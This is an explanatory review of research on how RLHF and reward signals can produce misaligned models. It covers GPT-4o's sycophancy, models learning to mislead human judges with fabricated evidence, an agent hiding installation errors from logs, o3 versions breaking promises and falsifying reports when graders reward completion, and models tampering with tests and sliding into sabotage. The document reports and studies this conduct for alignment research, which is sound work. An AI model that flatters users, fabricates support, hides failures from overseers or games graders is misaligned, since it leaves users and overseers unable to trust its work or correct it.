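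An average can hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which language models played the users and supplied the feedback. Even when only 2% of these simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no deterioration. An A/B test that reports average satisfaction would be even less likely to detect this pattern.

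### Whether the fault lay in RLHF or in one reward mix

A defender of RLHF can argue, with good support, that OpenAI gave one signal too much weight and lacked an obvious test. By OpenAI's account, its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored the correction on most prompts. Meta's policy with the lower Love weight did not produce the repetitive goodbyes that the other policy did. Reinforcement learning can also make a model less sycophantic if the reward penalizes unjustified agreement.

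The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and two years earlier Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in assistants from three companies. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

The defense convincingly explains why the April update was so much worse than earlier ones, but it does less to justify human approval as a target, because OpenAI needed other signals to counteract it. Developers can add such signals only for faults they already know about. By 2025 sycophancy had a name and a published test, and ordinary users could recognize the flattery within hours. A fault that pleased users but was harder to notice could have lasted much longer.

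Considering longer-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed in its first account, would not necessarily help. Users in the April trial returned more often to the sycophantic version, and Han and colleagues had chosen Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

### Remedies and later measurements

After the incident, OpenAI said it would treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try updates early.

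A more direct remedy is to change the reward by penalizing agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the reward gap, and the policy agrees 20% of the time, the same rate as before training. In practice, this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

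OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's main model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

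These are large improvements, although the fixed test may somewhat overstate GPT-5's progress, since OpenAI had trained the model on a score for the same fault. In outside tests of related behavior, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organization Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

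Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

Later measurements are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists tests of mental health and emotional reliance for ChatGPT's new default models of August 2026, but none specifically for sycophancy. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses met OpenAI's rules, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes these results as largely comparable.

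Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 prompts written to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, so developers' choices evidently matter a great deal. Adding a short profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were artificial, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion that what a chatbot remembers about its users can make it more sycophantic.

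## Question-answering and coding experiments: models that learn to convince mistaken judges

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within hours, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to notice. If people approve of it, RLHF trains the model to produce more answers like it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

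The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was an early, simple version of the problem. The reward model could not learn to tell a fake grasp from a real one from evaluators' choices, and OpenAI concluded in 2017 that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. The correct answers came from people who worked without a time limit.

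For the coding task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned both policies, each with 7 billion parameters, on good examples and then trained them with PPO. They trained the question-answering policy in two separate runs, one with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other with a general reward model trained on users' votes in Chatbot Arena.

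The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they imitated human judges with a simple rule. In a pilot study, judges had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The policy therefore got a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different judges (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

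### What happened to the judges' accuracy

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers to questions about passages. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice.

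Judges stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges approved. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rate could not rise just because the model failed on different questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
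|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the first, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They had already been wrong about more than 40% of the original model's answers.

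The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three experiments, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people, although with only ten judges the coding result was barely statistically significant. The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

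In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct. Correctness improved, and the models misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could start an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. Afterward, it stuck to one answer and supported it with plausible quotations or statistics. Its logical errors also became subtler. One judge accepted a wrong answer because the model backed it with made-up economic figures.

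The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer functions and more complicated control flow, so judges relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, a program passed all three tests that a judge wrote but only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program had passed 58.1%, but its structure was so clear that the judge found the missing condition by reading it.

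The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal state. They adapted an existing detector, which scored 99.3% (50% is chance) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. A detector that works on planted misbehavior may therefore miss misleading answers that arise in other ways.

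### A dispute about the training setup

Wen and colleagues describe their procedure as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems. During reinforcement learning, the software cut each passage so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage.

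The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it. Arguing more plausibly was almost the only way the policy could raise its score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a policy that could process longer texts, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and they also asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. To separate the causes, they kept the new policy and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline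 also depended on the older model or its prompts.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they reran only one of the three experiments. They found that the software for the coding task had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges can't check everything. Judging with limited information is reasonable to study, but their paper didn't mention the missing text. A developer who found such a fault in a production system would also fix it. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size.

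The judgments of the 45 human judges are still informative, because those who judged questions had the passages, yet accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The policy was trained with a reward model that couldn't check the facts, but it learned arguments that also worked on people who could check some of them. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the trainer lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

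### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this situation mathematically. They assume that the policy knows everything relevant about its task, while the judge sees only an observation, such as a log file. The judge forms a belief about what might have happened and chooses between two observations according to their expected value. For any behavior s, with true value G(s), the judged value is

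G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything the judge thinks may have happened, given the observation

The judge overestimates the behavior by the difference if the judged value is higher than the true value, and underestimates it if the judged value is lower. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in the observations, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average judged value.

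They define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to a truly optimal policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher judged value and makes the judge overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes the judge underestimate it less, but at the cost of a lower true value.

Overjustification can do harm even though it gives the judge better information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over those that are, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures.

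### A worked example with a log file

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the graphics chip. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. The judge would dislike this, so a hidden failure loses 1 more point. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

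A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the judge thinks these are equally likely, the log's judged value is −2. A visible failure has a judged value of 1 − 5 = −4, which is also its true value.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time:

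| Policy | True average value | Judged average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try both and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try both and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The judge would prefer the second policy if everything were visible, but RLHF selects the third. The third policy's successes are worth 11 points, and the judge values its failures at −2 instead of −5. This overestimate, called deceptive inflation, is 3 points per hidden failure, or 1.5 points on average over all attempts. RLHF would stop favoring hidden errors only if the judge put the probability that a silent log hides a failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

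More suspicion can cause the other failure, overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the judge values its log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and showing any errors has a judged value of −2.5, the highest of the three policies, so RLHF selects it. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, just so the judge can see that no errors are hidden. This reduces the true value by 3.5 points.

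### Why perfect predictions pass the errors on

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the reward model made mistakes when it failed to imitate its labeler. The log example has no such mistakes. The judge values the hidden failure 2 points above the visible one, so a reward model that predicts the judge's choices perfectly must score them with the same gap.

More comparisons or a larger reward model would only make this score more precise. Tests on new comparisons would not expose the problem, since the same judge would make the same mistake in them. A model trained on these choices with direct preference optimization also learns the error.

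Developers could try to correct for what the judge can't see. If they knew exactly what the judge believed after seeing each log, they could look for true values that would explain the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases, but in others the choices don't contain enough information to determine those values.

Their installation example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks both cases are equally likely, the judge's comparisons determine only the average of the two cases' values. A value of 10 for each fits the choices perfectly, but so does 110 with errors suppressed and −90 without. If the reward model learned the second pair, the agent would learn to suppress errors.

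In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modeled the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In practice, the method would require a description of what a real person believes about a complex task, which nobody knows how to write. It is easier to change what the judge sees, as OpenAI did with its depth cues for the robot hand.

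### Whether better judges would solve the problem

Judges in the 2024 experiments had three minutes, which may be too short to check an argument about a long passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the judges' expertise, so their results can't show how much changing either would help. They point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous people who may spend about a minute on an answer.

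OpenAI's work on code review suggests that more time helps less than one might expect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT to review programs with known bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about fifty minutes per program. Language models still caught substantially more bugs. The researchers think this was mainly because people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

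More time does not help when the relevant fact is missing. An expert who studied the driver's log for a week would still not know whether the agent had hidden an error.

Another objection is that the policies were small and are now several generations old. A more capable policy can more often earn approval by being right, and the improvement Chandna and colleagues got with the full passages is encouraging on that point. But it may also argue better for a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one or the right one is hard to explain.

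Newer experiments suggest that approval and truth still conflict. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after RLHF. The share of answers that evaluators gave the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning to persuade. The models made claims unsupported by the evidence they had been given. When the researchers asked them to identify such fabrications, versions from later in training did worse than earlier ones on the same set of claims. The models also did worse when asked while playing the persuader. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognize, so the models had not just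 learned to fabricate more subtly.

These models were explicitly trained to persuade, so the results are weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. They do reveal a problem with one possible remedy, asking a model whether its own claims are true. If training has damaged the model's ability to recognize its fabrications, an honest answer can still be wrong.

### CriticGPT: a model that helps people find errors

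The main response to these problems is to give human judges better help. In the same paper, McAleese and colleagues describe OpenAI's CriticGPT, a language model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on possible errors. A person then uses the comments to judge the answer.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, but people who can't find the bugs in a program may not be able to tell a good critique from a merely convincing one. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Since they knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic. The researchers estimate that getting the same improvement from a larger model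 without this training would take around 30 times as much pretraining compute.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. The second figure better reflects ordinary use, although a person had already caught those errors.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers the critic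 had flagged. Still, human review had evidently missed many errors in the data.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. It reported fewer false or trivial problems than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did, and the researchers call its rate "still quite high". Critics that found more real bugs usually invented more too. OpenAI could adjust the balance by having the model write many critiques and choosing one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each problem it pointed out. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques found more bugs but raised more false alarms. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

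People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that covered serious problems much more completely than critiques by unassisted people, and that included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60% of the time.

The help disappeared on the hardest problems, where people most need it. In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from ChatGPT but used only one critique of each solution, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the result.

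CriticGPT makes up for judges' lapses in attention and gaps in knowledge when the evidence is in the answer, but the labels then depend on the critic. If it regularly misses one kind of error, its users may overlook that error more confidently. They may also penalize good answers if it regularly reports a kind of error that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent new biases like these could make RLHF worse. They did not train a policy on critic-assisted labels, so they could not test whether finding more bugs led to a better model.

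### Constitutional AI: a model that judges by written principles

Anthropic had already replaced some of the human judges in 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. Instead, people wrote roughly ten principles, which the researchers called a constitution. The researchers still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

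The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often answered harmful requests. They asked it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it, often several times in a row. They fine-tuned a model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and the human comparisons of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.

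This fixed a consistent mistake by human labelers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests in Anthropic's earlier work. The assistant had learned to refuse controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation. With written principles, developers can correct such a fault by changing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new labels. The principles are also short enough for outsiders to read and criticize, which is hardly possible with tens of thousands of separate judgments.

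Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels of harm. The researchers had told the workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison partly measured evasiveness, which the new method was designed to reduce.

The method makes the policy depend on how a model interprets the principles, and on the few people who choose them. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research. They also warn that the approach further automates decisions and may obscure them. They think AI supervision can keep up with more capable systems only if the supervisor also becomes more capable and stays aligned with people's goals. The second condition assumes that developers have already solved, for the supervisor, much of the problem they want it to help with.

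An AI judge can read thousands of lines of a log without tiring, so it may find an error message that a person would miss. But neither can find a message that the agent kept out of the log. A principle against hiding failures gives the judge a reason to penalize a hidden failure, but doesn't help the judge detect one.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine human and AI judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models after pretraining, and describes human workers ranking the outputs. But Lambert says that a strong language model now supplies most preference labels. The two accounts are partly compatible, since companies such as NVIDIA still reuse existing human judgments.

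AI judges can apply written criteria to large numbers of answers at low cost, but a policy can learn to fool them too, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Programs that check answers avoid the problem of persuasion, but only if they check enough. In the coding experiment of Wen and colleagues, the reward came from a program rather than a learned model of human judgment. The policy learned to write wrong programs that looked right when the reward required passing only the two easiest tests, but it wrote correct programs more often when the reward required passing all the tests in the benchmark.

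## Experiments on reward-seeking: whether a model adopts the intended goal or pursues the score

The stricter reward in Wen and colleagues' coding experiment improved the programs, but the improvement does not show which goal the policy learned. It might have learned to write programs that work, or to write whatever the grader would score highly, where a grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as a set of tests or a reward model. Both goals produce the same programs as long as only working programs score highly.

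A model that has adopted the intended goal and a model that pursues the score can behave differently on tasks that nobody grades or that a grader judges badly. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects the grader to score them well, even when users or developers would want something else.

### Why scores cannot reveal the goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, and its scores did not show the difference.

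Developers can correct this fault by putting the coin in different places, because running right then scores badly. The same remedy may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates the grader will score highly wherever developers move the reward, so training won't penalize it.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra applied this kind of argument to human feedback in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra considered a very capable model that learns many kinds of tasks from people's ratings. An honest model and a reward-seeking one would score equally well if people always gave the highest rating to the answer they would want with full understanding. But people make mistakes, so an honest model loses reward when it tells raters something true that they wrongly reject, while a reward-seeking model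 tells them what they will rate highly. Cotra concluded that training would push the model toward pursuing the ratings unless developers took specific measures to prevent it.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning. By contrast, a model that wanted influence after its release would first have to work out that scoring well in training would help it get there. Redwood says the same of several motives related to reward-seeking, such as wanting to be the kind of model that training selects, which also need no such step.

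### Why training may still favor the intended goal

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict a model's motives from how well the resulting behavior scores in training and how likely each motive was beforehand. If two motives lead to equal scores, the one that was more likely beforehand is more likely to result from training.

The formula for the best policy in RLHF, with its factor of e^(r/β), gives the same answer. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, 95% of a model's answers come from trying to do what the user asked and 5% from reasoning about the grader. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the shares stay at 95% and 5%. If β is 0.05 and answers that come from reasoning about the grader earn 0.02 more reward on average, their share would rise to 7%. If they earn 0.2 more, it would rise to 74%.

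The intended goal is therefore well protected when the grader is accurate and the model starts out well, and poorly protected when a capable model can often gain by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Developers can improve both the grader and the model's starting condition. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects what the training reinforces, including a rich-get-richer effect in which behavior that is already common gets more reinforcement. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training can only reward or penalize motives that the model tries out. If the model almost never reasons about graders, training has few chances to reward that reasoning.

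A model can get a high reward without having any concept of reward. A chess program mostly learns how to play chess, and much of what a language model learns from coding tasks is presumably how to write code. High scores alone are therefore not evidence of reward-seeking.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking refers to what a model does to get a high score, while reward-seeking refers to why it acts as it does. Meinke (2026), one of Højmark's coauthors, distinguishes the two with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

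| | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **No thought of reward** | A model solves a coding task as its developers intended | A program in a boat-racing game goes in circles to collect points |
| **Reward-seeking** | A model decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice | A model fakes a test result because it expects a higher score |

The bottom left cell worries Meinke most, because such a model behaves well under supervision and may stop doing so when it expects no grader or a poor one. It would pass most behavioral tests. A model that reward-hacks out of a narrow habit may be easier to catch and correct, since it does the same thing whether or not anyone is checking.

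Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which is a stronger claim than the published experiments support. Developers do report many examples of models thinking about their graders, but this is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a willingness to follow the grader against the user. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which early versions of the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

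### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure that willingness, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader and measured how much its behavior changed. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does.

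The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can be suspicious of such claims, as their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote the code the user would like.

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, as though a made-up claim were true. The researchers then trained the model they wanted to test on these documents, the same way models learn from ordinary text. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never how an AI model responded. A model that changed its behavior had therefore inferred how to act from the documents rather than copied an example.

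The first experiments concerned Python style choices in which neither option is wrong, such as putting text in single or double quotes, or building a list with a loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them. In early tests, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and started using them.

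To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred style A and the other party preferred style B, and the other copy learned the reverse. The result is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

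If the first copy uses A 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero. To average across tasks, the researchers used log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), in which a rise from 90% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 59%. Otherwise, there would be little room to measure a change in a style that a model already used almost all the time.

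The researchers checked the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the party the copy was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's lean toward the grader. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

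### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

The main experiments used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used four parties: an automatic code grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law. They expected the law to matter least. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions, or 144 copies in all. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

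The average gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed little. More training made the model respond more strongly to its beliefs about the grader in particular.

Another possible explanation is that later versions absorbed the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties are only limited evidence against this, because strengthening a near-zero preference leaves it near zero. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this and several other explanations, including the longer reasoning of later versions, and found that none adequately explained the increase.

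The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but smaller and less certain on moral dilemmas and more realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have been less inclined to seek reward there, or they may have recalled the documents less often.

An earlier OpenAI study of the same run had found that the model reasoned more about feedback and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, as training went on. But on tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader at nearly the same rate, in 30% and 32% of cases. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late version answered 4. The change during training appears more clearly when the researchers alter the model's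 beliefs.

### Promises and false reports

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a more important behavior, honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

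| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version sometimes stated its reasoning. In one case, it recalled that the leadership would regard a broken promise as a failure, noted that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it.

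Before it was given any of the documents, the late version of the model already broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task, and it would have seemed honest to anyone who saw only this behavior.

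For the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern as the table, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

### How far the o3 results reach

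The run included no safety training, so the results show what training for capabilities did to one model, not how the o3 that OpenAI released behaves. Safety training might have reduced the reward-seeking. It might also have taught the model only that graders reward honesty, which would have improved its test results in much the same way as the documents did. The researchers did not follow the model through safety training, so they can't tell which would have happened.

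Højmark and colleagues have some evidence for the more worrying outcome. Several of them had earlier studied training models against scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims. They found that the benefits of this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The tasks were mostly short and simple, and all the results came from a single run. A first attempt to repeat the experiment on another model, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), did not find the effect. It tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect may therefore not follow from all such training, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before their method worked reliably. They say that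 a missing effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that training it on the documents didn't work.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behavior

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to hack. Redwood Research trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that rewarded passing tests by any means, and both learned to tamper with the tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, the average gap in the grader's favor on one coding style had grown from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them to follow the grader more generally.

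Anthropic found more serious effects in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, including by attempting sabotage. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study is better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often it happens.

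They then tried to fix the model with ordinary RLHF on chat-like prompts. Afterward, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work over several steps. Testing the model only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

The model had learned to behave well in the kind of situation where RLHF had rewarded good behavior. InstructGPT's reading skills had declined for a similar reason. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context too. A model may try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat but reason about graders in an agentic task that looks like its training.

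Using more varied situations in RLHF helped Anthropic's model. So did inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Cheating then no longer conflicts with what the developers appear to want, so the model has less reason to learn to go against them. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, citing a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which it still led to undesirable behavior in some contexts.

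### Rewarding beneficial traits

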